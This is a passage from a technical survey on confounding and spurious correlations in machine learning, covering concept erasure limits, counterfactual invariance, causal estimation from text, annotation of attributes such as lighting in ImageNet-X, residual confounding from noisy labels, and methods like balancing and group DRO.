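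These losses come entirely from the correlation in the sample. If a developer balances disease rates across hospitals before erasing the hospital information, H(Y|Z) returns to 1 bit and the limit no longer forces any loss of information about the disease. Balancing does not help when the same word or image region carries information about both the disease and the hospital.

### Erasure without a chosen target

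Sometimes a developer wants to remove Z and keep everything else, because other people will use the representation for tasks of their own. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the same chain rule to prove that in this case I(R;X) ≤ H(X|Z), where X is the original input. The paper makes these assumptions:

- The erasure method sees only X, so R can depend on Z only through X.
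- X, R and Z each have a finite number of possible values.
- Inputs with different values of Z never coincide, so X always reveals Z.
- There are more possible inputs than values of Z.

The third assumption is reasonable for hospitals, which leave recognisable traces in their X-rays, but less so for an author's gender, because a short text may contain no trace of it.

A representation reaches the limit if R and Z together are enough to reconstruct X. According to the paper, this requires the groups to have the same distribution up to a relabelling of the inputs. Suppose there are four equally likely X-rays, one diseased and one healthy from each of two hospitals, A and B. A representation that merges the two diseased images, and the two healthy ones, hides the hospital and keeps 1 of the 2 bits in X, the most the limit allows. Merging A's diseased image with B's healthy one, and A's healthy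 image with B's diseased one, also hides the hospital and keeps 1 bit, but that bit is useless for diagnosis. For equally likely inputs, the paper's method permits either pairing. A high score for total information preserved therefore doesn't guarantee that a representation keeps the information about a particular target.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a representation can hide Z completely and preserve all other content if that content is independent of Z. They acknowledge that it cannot do both if the content is entangled with Z, although small amounts of dependence caused only small losses in their simulation. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested real representations and found that erasure preserved more useful information when more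 capable models had separated the factors better.

### A weaker demand

A developer can instead require the predictions to be independent of Z among examples with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Diseased patients must then be as likely to receive a positive result at A as at B, and the same applies to healthy patients. The overall share of positive results may still differ between the hospitals. A perfect predictor meets this requirement without losing accuracy, because it gives every diseased patient a positive result and every healthy patient a negative one. Researchers in algorithmic fairness call this condition equalized odds, and call independence across all examples demographic parity.

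Meeting the condition may lower an imperfect predictor's accuracy. In the two-hospital example, a model that uses only the visible signs of disease meets the condition but scores 75% on the training mix, compared with 80% for the hospital-only model.

Funke and colleagues compare the two demands in a problem small enough to solve exactly. A linear model estimates two quantities from noisy measurements and stores each estimate in a separate component. The quantities have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data and 0 in the test data.

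| Requirement on the two components | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Fully independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent once the true value of either quantity is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Requiring full independence from the confounder fails even with complete labels, because accurate estimates of two correlated quantities are also correlated. Requiring only conditional independence lowers performance by one percentage point in training and makes the model insensitive to a change in that correlation.

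### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of causation

Both demands concern groups of examples, whereas counterfactual invariance applies to each example separately. It requires the prediction to stay the same when Z is changed and everything else is left alone. Veitch and colleagues write this as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input that would have resulted if Z had been z. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the sentiment a model assigns to it.

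Ordinary data contain only one version of each example, so a developer cannot check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead rely on the independence conditions it implies, which depend on the direction of causation.

In film reviews, for example, the reviewer's rating Y shapes the text, and the genre Z is the confounder. If horror films have higher ratings in the collection, their reviews also contain more praise, so a model that relies only on praise will correctly give them higher scores on average. Requiring independence from genre across all examples would penalise the model for this. Requiring it only among reviews with the same rating would still let the model use praise, because at a given rating praise is equally common in horror reviews and other reviews.

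The text can also cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Here Y is the vote and Z is the review's sentiment. Book reviews may be more positive than other reviews, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily. If sentiment does not affect writing quality, the two are independent across all reviews. They are linked among helpful reviews, however, because a negative shoe review needs better writing than a positive book review to be voted helpful. The right requirement is therefore independence from sentiment across all examples, since requiring it within each label would penalise the use of writing quality. If the link between Y and Z comes from selection instead of a common cause, the within-label requirement can be the right one.

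In one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, the label caused the text. Penalising any overall dependence on sentiment was the wrong constraint for that dataset, and it made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text is often debatable. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that a writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have read the text and then chosen a label. Veitch and colleagues treat the sentence pairs in MNLI, a widely used inference dataset, as caused by their labels, because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. Joshi and colleagues apply a causal model to the same dataset, but in their model the words cause the label.

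Meeting the right statistical condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose a model would call half of all patients ill only if hospital A had scanned them, and the other half ill only if hospital B had. If each hospital scans equal numbers from the two halves, the model calls 50% of patients ill at both, yet every result depends on the hospital. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions would change in this way. They also show that if the confounder Z affects every input variable, the only invariant predictors are almost always constants, which give everyone the same answer. Their proof covers discrete variables and allows exceptions, such as a scanner that doubles the brightness of every pixel but leaves the ratios between pixels unchanged. Still, the result gives reason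 to doubt that a useful invariant predictor exists when a scanner alters the whole image in complicated ways.

Invariance can also discard information that would be useful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail causes the helpful votes, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore that detail because sentiment influenced it.

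### When no comparable text exists

Adjusting for a confounder requires overlap, meaning that both values of the attribute under study occur among otherwise comparable examples. Text can violate this requirement. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite complaints receive faster replies. Topic and writing level may affect both politeness and reply time. The text contains both confounders, but the researcher can't adjust for them by comparing polite and rude complaints with the same text, because the text also fully determines whether a complaint is polite. The probability of politeness given the text is therefore always 0 or 1.

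Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a two-stage remedy. They first train a language model to predict each text's outcome if it counts as polite and if it counts as rude. These two predictions summarise what in the text matters for the outcome and leave out wording that only reveals politeness. They then estimate the probability that a text is polite from the two predictions alone, and use that probability to reweight the comparison. Texts with similar predicted outcomes can differ in politeness, which restores the overlap.

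The remedy depends on several conditions:

- The text contains every common cause of politeness and the outcome.
- Readers always perceive the tone that the writer intended.
- The parts of the text that act as confounders do not themselves determine politeness.
- The outcome model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of texts.

The third condition matters most, because if every urgent complaint were rude and every other complaint polite, no method could separate the effect of urgency from that of tone. A researcher with a good outcome model can detect this problem, because the estimated probabilities in the second stage will be close to 0 or 1. The method measures only the direct effect of tone and excludes any effect through parts of the text that tone and other properties shape together.

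Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. In seven of eight settings, the method was less biased than a model using only the outcome predictions. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, compared with 0% to 2% for the simpler model. Among real complaints to a US financial regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely to receive a reply within 15 days before adjustment. After adjustment, politeness was estimated to increase the chance of a reply in that time by 20 points.

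### Evidence worth keeping

Joshi and colleagues object that much of what researchers call spurious in language is evidence a competent reader needs. They use two quantities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. The film title "Titanic" in a review is low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only together with the words around it.

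Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI with an artificial "!!" at the end of a sentence and with the share of words that the two sentences have in common. The training data were balanced, so neither feature predicted the label. Erasing "!!" from the representation had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced it. The entropy limit above cannot explain this loss, because balancing had already removed the correlation. They attribute it to the features that word overlap forms in combination with other words.

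Eisenstein shows that correlations alone cannot identify which features affect the label. If half of the positive and half of the negative reviews contain a negated phrase, negation is uncorrelated with sentiment, even though adding or removing it reverses the meaning of a sentence. Conversely, "pizza" can be correlated with positive reviews without affecting their sentiment.

The conflict over negation depends partly on what the developer requires of the model. Requiring counterfactual invariance, meaning that predictions stay the same when "not" is removed, would be a mistake because removing the word changes the correct answer. A model with perfect understanding can still meet a weaker requirement, that its predictions be independent of negation among examples with the same label. Veitch and colleagues applied this weaker requirement to MNLI, and it improved worst-group accuracy with only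 a small loss of overall accuracy.

Whether to remove a background or a hospital depends on whether its relation to the target will last. If the signs are right 75% of the time, the hospital-only model is more accurate only while the hospital matches the diagnosis in more than 75% of new cases. A fall of just over five points from the training rate would therefore make the signs the better guide. When the relation comes from how someone assembled the dataset, there is little reason to expect it to last.

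A patient's age can be legitimate evidence about a brain tumour, because the link between the two is real and may hold at other hospitals. If it does, removing information about age would reduce accuracy for no benefit. But if a doctor already takes age into account and wants an independent reading of the scan, a model that also relies on age will lead the doctor to count the same evidence twice.

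When Z is recorded separately, a developer can remove it from the model and add it back afterwards. For example, a developer can build a predictor that uses only the lungs, then use Bayes' rule to combine its evidence with the hospital's current disease rate. The hospital can update that rate without retraining the model. This does not work for the word "not", because its effect on the answer depends on the rest of the sentence.

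## Measuring style, lighting, viewpoint and background

Few datasets label writing style, lighting, viewpoint or background, so someone must add the labels before a developer can adjust for these attributes. The labels are hard to produce, and even a modest error rate leaves much of the confounding in place.

### Why these attributes resist annotation

Nobody has a complete list of the attributes that might matter. In *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) chose 16 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a later re-annotation of ImageNet, uses a different list: crowds, reflections, renditions and visible text. Visible text affects accuracy but is not among the 16 attributes in ImageNet-X. On 284 images marked as containing text, models trained on both images and language were 6 to 16 percentage points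 more accurate than on comparable images overall, while EfficientNetV2, which was trained only on images and class labels, was 6.7 points less accurate.

Many attributes also vary by degree and have no natural unit. One photograph can be slightly or much darker than another, and one review can be more formal than another. Camera settings do have units, and *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) sorts exposure into 16 classes and aperture into 17. But a picture's brightness also depends on the scene and on later editing. A yes-or-no label such as "dark" ignores variation within each category, so adjusting for the label leaves that variation uncontrolled.

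People discount lighting and viewpoint when they look at things. A white shirt looks white in sunlight and in shade, and a chair seen from behind is still recognizable as a chair. Annotators may therefore not notice the variation they are meant to label. ImageNet-X gives indirect support for this, since Idrissi and colleagues had annotators compare several images because they considered such factors difficult to annotate from just one.

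Some cues are invisible, so annotators can't label them by looking. Ramos and colleagues studied 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into representations. They compressed each ImageNet picture by one of six amounts and trained a linear probe to identify the amount. With some encoders trained on pictures and captions, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also hid 95% of each photograph in another collection to suppress its subject. With some encoders, a probe still identified the camera's manufacturer in over 30% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. Cameras write many such labels into the image file, but most datasets omit them.

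Traces of compression did little harm when compression was unrelated to the subject of the picture. But the accuracy of some encoders changed markedly when pictures of the correct class had one level of compression and all others had another.

A label for writing style usually comes from the text it describes. In their review, Keith and colleagues describe two common methods: word lists, with categories such as tentativeness and negative emotion, and classifiers trained on annotated examples. Both compute the label from words that the main model also reads. If "tentative" means that a text contains enough words like "perhaps", there is no separate record to check the label against, as there is for which hospital took an X-ray.

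Annotation is also expensive. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), a paper on models that link images and language, criticises human searches for spurious attributes for their "extremely high labor costs" and for relying on subjective judgement, which can pick out attributes that are present only by chance.

### ImageNet-X

Idrissi and colleagues had people label all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 of its training images. The annotator saw each image beside three prototypes of the same class and ticked every factor that made it different. The 16 factors were:

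- pose, background, colour, pattern, shape, texture and overall style
- an object that is larger or smaller in the frame, or lighting that is brighter or darker
- an object that is partly out of view, blocked by another object or blocked by a person
- the presence of other prominent objects, and an unusual subcategory, such as a minivan among cars

Annotators also described the difference in a sentence and in a single word. The 20 most common single words, such as "close-up" and "grass", each fitted one of the 16 factors. After training the annotators and checking a subset with several reviewers, the researchers assigned one person to each image, so agreement between annotators cannot be calculated for the whole dataset.

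| Factor | Validation images | Share of validation set | Share of training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 80% | 86% |
| Background | 35,467 | 71% | 80% |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 31% | 57% |
| Colour | 12,995 | 26% | 31% |
| Style | 574 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Darker | 515 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Brighter | 95 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The low counts for lighting could mean that lighting rarely varies in ImageNet or that annotators rarely notice when it does. The wording of the form partly explains why the counts for lighting are lower than those for background. Almost any two photographs have different backgrounds, so "different" is nearly always true, whereas "darker" requires a noticeable change in one direction. If the prototypes had ordinary lighting, a large share of images should be at least slightly darker and a similar share slightly brighter. About 99% of images received neither label, so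 annotators must have ignored small differences. Because the counts do not show how large a difference had to be before annotators marked it, they are weak evidence that lighting rarely varies.

Comparing each image's average pixel brightness with that of its prototypes would help settle the question, but not completely, because a picture of a black cat in sunlight is also dark.

The prototypes may also explain why "darker" is five times as common as "brighter". They are the images that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled correctly with the most confidence, and such images may be unusually well lit. If ResNet-50 relies partly on grass as a shortcut for recognising cows, the prototype cows will also stand on grass, and grass will count as the normal background for a cow.

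The figures for pattern raise doubts about consistency. Idrissi and colleagues describe the training and validation sets as very similar, yet annotators ticked pattern for 31% of one and 57% of the other. The samples are too large for chance to explain this gap, so either the images differ or annotators used the label differently in the two rounds. The form also changed between rounds, with the training version splitting pose into two factors.

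Rare labels also make it hard to measure a model's weaknesses. For their analysis of 2,200 models, Idrissi and colleagues kept only the most salient factor for each image, which left 45 images labelled "brighter". If a model classifies 80% of those correctly, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 12 percentage points.

A developer also cannot use the background label to adjust for background, because the label records that the background differs from the prototypes but not whether it is water, grass or a living room.

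### Labels from models

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can label images much more cheaply than people can. *Black Sheep in the Herd* compares an automatic method for finding spurious attributes with human annotation, by removing the attributes each found and measuring accuracy on images unlike the training data. The automatic method matched or beat human annotation. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), software suggests attributes that might explain a vision-language model's mistake, people edit the suggestions, and the software generates test pictures from the edited versions. Other methods group similar maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, which avoids having to name attributes.

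*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal features of image generators, reports how often a vision-language model's labels matched a human annotator's. They agreed on 81% to 99.7% of pictures in tasks about colour and negation. Their object counts matched for 72% of pictures and differed by at most one for 96%. Agreement was lowest, at 63%, for reflections, the category closest to lighting. In one set of 85 pictures, the annotator labelled the reflection as gone in 44 and the model in only 16. Only one person labelled these pictures, so the disagreement does not show whether the annotator or the model was wrong.

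Such differences can change a study's conclusion. With human labels, one colour experiment in *DifFRACT* found a gap of 7.9 percentage points between two conditions, but the gap fell to 2.5 points with the model's labels and was no longer statistically significant.

### What a label that is 90% accurate leaves behind

Residual confounding is the confounding that remains after adjusting for an imperfect measure. To see how large it can be, take the two hospitals from earlier, with 1,000 X-rays each and disease rates of 80% at A and 20% at B. Suppose the hospital label is right 90% of the time, regardless of the diagnosis, and a developer reweights the data so that each combination of recorded hospital and diagnosis counts as 500 images.

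| Recorded hospital and diagnosis | Truly from A | Truly from B | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 720 | 20 | 740 | 500/740 = 0.68 |
| A, healthy | 180 | 80 | 260 | 500/260 = 1.92 |
| B, diseased | 80 | 180 | 260 | 500/260 = 1.92 |
| B, healthy | 20 | 720 | 740 | 500/740 = 0.68 |

Disease is now equally common under each recorded label. For the images that truly came from A, the weighted totals are

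diseased: 720 × 500/740 + 80 × 500/260 ≈ 486 + 154 = 640,

healthy: 180 × 500/260 + 20 × 500/740 ≈ 346 + 14 = 360.

The disease rate at A has fallen only from 80% to 64%. By the same arithmetic, the rate at B has risen from 20% to 36%. The gap between the hospitals has shrunk from 60 points to 28, so 47% of it remains.

A 10% error rate does so much damage because the errors are concentrated among the patients with high weights. Of the 260 healthy patients recorded at A, 80 (31%) came from B. The developer counts these 80 patients nearly twice to balance hospital A, but they don't help balance it.

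| Accuracy of the hospital label | Disease rate at A after reweighting | Disease rate at B after reweighting | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 99% | 52% | 48% | 6% |
| 95% | 58% | 42% | 27% |
| 90% | 64% | 36% | 47% |
| 80% | 72% | 28% | 74% |

The network can exploit the remaining gap because it recognises the hospital from the pixels, not from the faulty label. Suppose again that the visible signs of disease are right 75% of the time. Reweighting has still helped, because the signs now predict disease better than the hospital, which is right 64% of the time. But positive signs mean an 84% chance of disease at A and 63% at B. If the balancing had worked, the chance would be 75% at both.

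A developer who knows the error rate can choose better weights. With a label that is 90% accurate, replacing the weights 0.68 and 1.92 with 0.39 and 2.73 brings the disease rate to 50% at both true hospitals. At 80% accuracy, the smaller weight falls to zero, which discards every diseased patient recorded at A and every healthy one recorded at B. Below 80%, no set of positive weights balances the true hospitals. These results assume that errors are unrelated to the diagnosis, which may not hold for an attribute that an annotator or a model judges from the image itself.

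In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) tested a correction for classifier errors when estimating a causal effect. Their study had errors in the treatment (the supposed cause) rather than the confounder, but the arithmetic is similar. Their formula divides by 1 − ε − δ, where ε and δ are the error rates among examples recorded as having and not having the treatment. In the hospital example, the disease rates under the recorded labels are 74% and 26%, a gap of 48 points. Dividing by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 gives the true gap of 60. If the label were right only 55% of the time, the divisor would be 0.1, and a one-point error in the measured gap would become a ten-point error in the result.

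Wood-Doughty and colleagues saw this instability when they estimated error rates from a small labelled set. Their corrected estimates fluctuated enormously. On simulated text, where the classifier was almost perfect, treating its output as the truth worked much better than correcting it. They suggest using the correction to bound the error instead of producing a single corrected estimate.

### Text and images as stand-ins for a confounder

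Many researchers adjust for the text or image directly instead of labelling the confounder, assuming that the text or image contains it. Most studies of this approach concern causal effects. The treatment and outcome are ordinary columns of data, and only the confounder comes from the text. For example, Keith and colleagues describe a study of alcohol use and academic success among more than 63,000 students on Twitter. The study had no demographic data, so it compared students who, judging by their earlier posts, were about equally likely to mention alcohol. Keith and colleagues warn against adjusting for all available text without human checks, because nobody could then diagnose the errors. They also ask whether a text might contain consequences of the treatment and outcome as well as confounders, in which case adjusting for it could add bias.

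In *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, Weld, West and colleagues (2020) ran 648 experiments to test how well common methods adjust for confounders. They took real Reddit and Twitter histories, assigned each user to one of two hidden classes, and added posts about events such as illness. Class was the confounder because it affected both the simulated treatment and the simulated outcome, and the added posts were the only evidence of a user's class. The researchers knew the true effect because they had simulated the treatments and outcomes.

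In one test the treatment helped one class and harmed the other equally, so its average effect was zero, but eight of the nine methods produced a statistically significant estimate. Methods that summarised each history by its topics did worst in most tests, probably because a few revealing posts barely affect the topics of a long history. In one test they were no better than making no adjustment. A method built on BERT, a pretrained language model, did best overall, but it had trouble distinguishing users with three illness posts from users with one, and it got worse quickly with less training data.

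A more accurate classifier does not necessarily give a better causal estimate. Many of these methods predict who received the treatment and then compare treated and untreated people with similar predictions. When Weld and colleagues made the two groups less alike, treatment became easier to predict but the estimates got worse, because fewer comparable people remained. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) also found no reliable link between a classifier's accuracy and the error of the causal estimate.

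Even text that reveals the confounder almost perfectly may not be enough to remove confounding. In *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) started with a randomised experiment that swapped the order of two buttons on an academic search engine's pages about papers. This gave them the true effect of button order on clicks. They then selectively discarded observations to link button order to the paper's field, physics or medicine. A classifier could identify the field from the title and abstract with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect).

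| Adjustment | Average error, as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| True field | 12% |
| Text, linear models | 47% to 191% |
| Text, decision trees | 13% to 24% |

The linear models therefore did more harm than good, although the words identified the field. They had to learn from thousands of words how text related to the button order and to clicks, and they overfitted. For instance, their average precision in predicting the button order fell from 0.89 on training data to 0.59 on new data.

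Arno, Rabaey and Demeester (2024), in *From Text to Treatment Effects*, compared treatment-effect estimates based on text representations with estimates based on the true values of the confounders. They used artificial patient records in which five symptoms influenced both whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics and how long the patient stayed at home. A language model wrote a clinical note for each patient. With 3,000 training records, pretrained representations of the notes gave better estimates of each patient's treatment effect than omitting the symptoms, but worse ones than the true symptoms. With 300 records, even the true symptoms usually helped little. Arno and colleagues suggest that the representations contain most of the information about the symptoms, but in an entangled form. They did not test this, and a small network may have needed more than 3,000 examples to extract the symptoms.

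Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that pretrained representations can be sufficient for estimating an average effect and a valid confidence interval. Their method, double machine learning, models both the treatment and the outcome and combines the two so that their errors partly cancel. The main conditions are:

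- Adjusting for the representation gives the same average effect as adjusting for the original text or image, which must itself contain every confounder.
- Every example could have received either treatment, given its representation.
- The treatment and outcome depend on the representation in a way that is smooth and simple enough for a neural network to learn quickly.

The last condition concerns the steps that make up each model. Each step has p inputs and a smoothness s, which is roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. The smallest s/p in the outcome model times the smallest s/p in the treatment model must exceed 1/4. Schulte and colleagues found that representations of chest X-rays had 1,024 numbers but varied in only about 12 independent directions. If the hardest step in each model has 12 inputs, and the two steps are equally smooth, their smoothness must exceed 6. With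 1,024 inputs, it would have to exceed 512.

The choice of estimator matters because a pretrained network's representation can be rotated without changing the network's output, so information about one attribute is likely to be spread over many coordinates. That makes two common methods a poor fit: the lasso, a linear method that selects a few important coordinates, and random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time. Both gave biased estimates when Schulte and colleagues simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on the sentiment of film reviews, while an ordinary linear model within double machine learning gave unbiased estimates. The same pattern appeared when the simulations used pneumonia in children's X-rays instead of sentiment. In a test with only 500 X-rays, a pretrained network removed the bias but networks trained from scratch did not.

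These experiments suit the method well. Sentiment is prominent in film reviews, and the X-ray network had learned from other chest X-rays, so its representation was likely to contain signs of pneumonia. A representation might retain less information about lighting or compression. Ramos and colleagues found that encoders trained on copies of each picture with heavily altered colour and framing generally kept fewer traces of processing. This makes such an encoder less likely to be misled by those traces, but also less useful for adjusting for them. Without a label for the confounder, a researcher cannot easily check whether the representation contains information about it.

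The positive result also does not apply directly to a classifier that predicts Y from the text or image itself. A representation that includes the confounder along with everything else is enough to estimate the effect of a separate treatment, but a diagnostic model given that representation can use the confounder as a shortcut.

### Proposing attributes and testing whether a model uses them

A developer who does not know which attribute to measure could let a language model suggest some. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, does this for text classifiers in four steps:

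1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for negation. A second language model reviews the code.
2. The program runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for confirmation.
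3. It then examines texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will predict the associated label too often for these texts.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops enough on average, the program concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

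On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier, the method selected ten patterns, including negation and word overlap. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither model relied on it.

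In two sets of film reviews, 13 patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them. *UNMASK* explains that sentiment words are the evidence the task is meant to use. An edit that preserves a review's sentiment presumably swaps one sentiment word for another, which leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

The method can also replace some human labels. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it found words for six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". It also found patterns that the human labels did not cover, such as interjections and frequent use of "you". Retraining BERT's last layer on a balanced sample, with groups defined by these patterns, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for the same technique with human labels.

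The models that check the edits also make mistakes. The model that judged whether an edit had kept the correct label agreed with the human majority on 80.3% of 1,350 test items, though these items came from a set chosen because people disagreed about them. In a direct check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

An edit may also change more than the pattern. When a text contains several patterns, the method usually removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. Because every pattern must be a line of code that returns true or false, the method cannot detect reliance on topic or writing style.

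## Training methods tested against a known confounder

When a dataset has labels for the confounder, researchers can measure how well a training method handles it. They set the strength of the link between the confounder and the target in the training data, reverse the link in the test data, and see how far accuracy falls. Ordinary training often does badly in these tests. Balancing the data is hard to beat when enough training examples go against the link, but no method is reliable when only a handful do.

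### Setting the link and reversing it

A researcher can link a confounder to the label by adding a feature to the inputs, such as a watermark, or by choosing which existing examples to include. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) selected training and test sets from a larger collection of texts so that a chosen share b of the examples with the confounder Z = 1 had a positive label. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both sets and kept the overall frequency of each label and each confounder value the same, so only the link between the two changed. They did not alter any text or label.

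One task was to predict whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. When b is 0.9 in the training set, 90% of the men in it live in New York and 90% of the women in Los Angeles. In a test set with b = 0.1, 90% of the men live in Los Angeles and 90% of the women in New York. As the difference in b between the training and test sets grew, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from 85% to 60% on one dataset.

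Landeiro and Culotta also used a naturally occurring reversal. The task was to predict a Canadian politician's party from their speeches, and the confounder was whether that party was in government. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament, but the Conservatives were in power by the 39th.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a widely used image test made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The published code lets other researchers change the backgrounds and group sizes.

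### Why training takes up the confounder

Networks often learn the confounder even when the true signal would classify every training example correctly. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn. Delzer and Bender trained networks on several image datasets in which the confounder matched the label 98% of the time. In one, the label was the brightness of a small square and the confounder was the brightness of the background. Worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. In another, the label was whether a person had blond hair and the confounder was the person's gender, a more complex visual cue than background brightness. Worst-group accuracy was 38.2%.

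The targets in those two datasets also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the confounder. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) made the cues equally predictive. In one of its datasets, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each identified its class perfectly during training. When tested on images in which these cues indicated different classes, the networks relied heavily on colour and little on orientation.

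In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) identify two further causes, which operate even when the true signal is simple and sufficient. The first, which they call a geometric skew, arises because a large model can memorise the few examples that break the link between the confounder and the label.

Suppose a linear model is trained on 800 images, and the confounder matches the label in 784 of them. The model can use the true signal, which always matches the label but is faint (strength 0.1), and the confounder (strength 1). It can also memorise any image through a feature unique to that image (strength 1). Training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label.

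| Images that break the link | Contribution of the true signal | Contribution of the confounder | Score of a new image that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.59 | −0.20 (wrong) |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.41 | +0.14 (right) |

When 16 training images break the link between the confounder and the label, the easiest solution is to use the confounder for most images and memorise the exceptions. The model then classifies all the training images correctly but misclassifies every new image that breaks the link. With 32 exceptions, memorising them becomes hard enough that the model relies mainly on the true signal.

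The second cause, a statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. In the example with 16 exceptions, the weight on the confounder at first grows nearly ten times as fast as the weight on the true signal (0.96 versus 0.1). Once the model classifies the majority confidently, those images produce little error, and only the few exceptions push the confounder's weight back down. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this correction can be extremely slow.

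### How the methods work

**Balancing** makes every combination of label and confounder equally common. Downsampling discards examples from the larger groups, and upsampling repeats examples from the smaller ones. In the two-hospital example, downsampling keeps 800 of the 2,000 X-rays, as matching does, and upsampling has the same effect as reweighting.

**Back-door adjustment** is the version of stratification described earlier, in which the model receives the confounder as an extra input during training. Landeiro and Culotta applied it to logistic regression, a linear classifier usually trained with a penalty on large weights. When the model receives gender directly, words that indicate gender improve its predictions less, so the penalty shrinks their weights. Multiplying the gender input by 10 strengthens this effect, because a weight a tenth as large then has the same influence on the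 prediction and incurs a hundredth of the penalty.

On the Twitter task, when the link differed sharply between training and test data, the stronger version was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary training and about 15 points more accurate than the standard version. It lost about 2 points when the link did not change. Downsampling did equally well on Twitter but was about 10 points less accurate than the other methods on film reviews. Few positive reviews were of horror films, so it had to discard most of the data. After the change of government in Canada, downsampling was best at first, but back-door adjustment overtook it once the training data included 58 examples from the new parliament.

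The adjustment needs accurate labels for the confounder. When Landeiro and Culotta (2017) deliberately mislabelled the gender of 20% of users, the standard deviation of the classifier's F1 score across different shifts rose from 0.028 to 0.062. They also tested a correction for cases in which a second classifier has to guess the gender. Errors in the guesses make the correlation between gender and location look weaker than it is, so they estimated the true correlation from the second classifier's error rate and changed guessed labels until their correlation with location matched the estimate. With a gender classifier whose F1 score was 0.784, the correction worked about as well as having the true labels. When that score fell below about 0.65, the correction did worse than using the guesses unchanged.

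**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It gives each group a weight, multiplies that weight by e^(ηL) at each step, where L is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If four groups have equal weights of 0.25 and losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.1, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to 0.13, 0.13, 0.37 and 0.37, so training concentrates on the two groups with the higher loss. The method fails if the network memorises the small groups, because the training loss is then low for every group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* therefore combines the method with a strong penalty on large network weights or stops training early.

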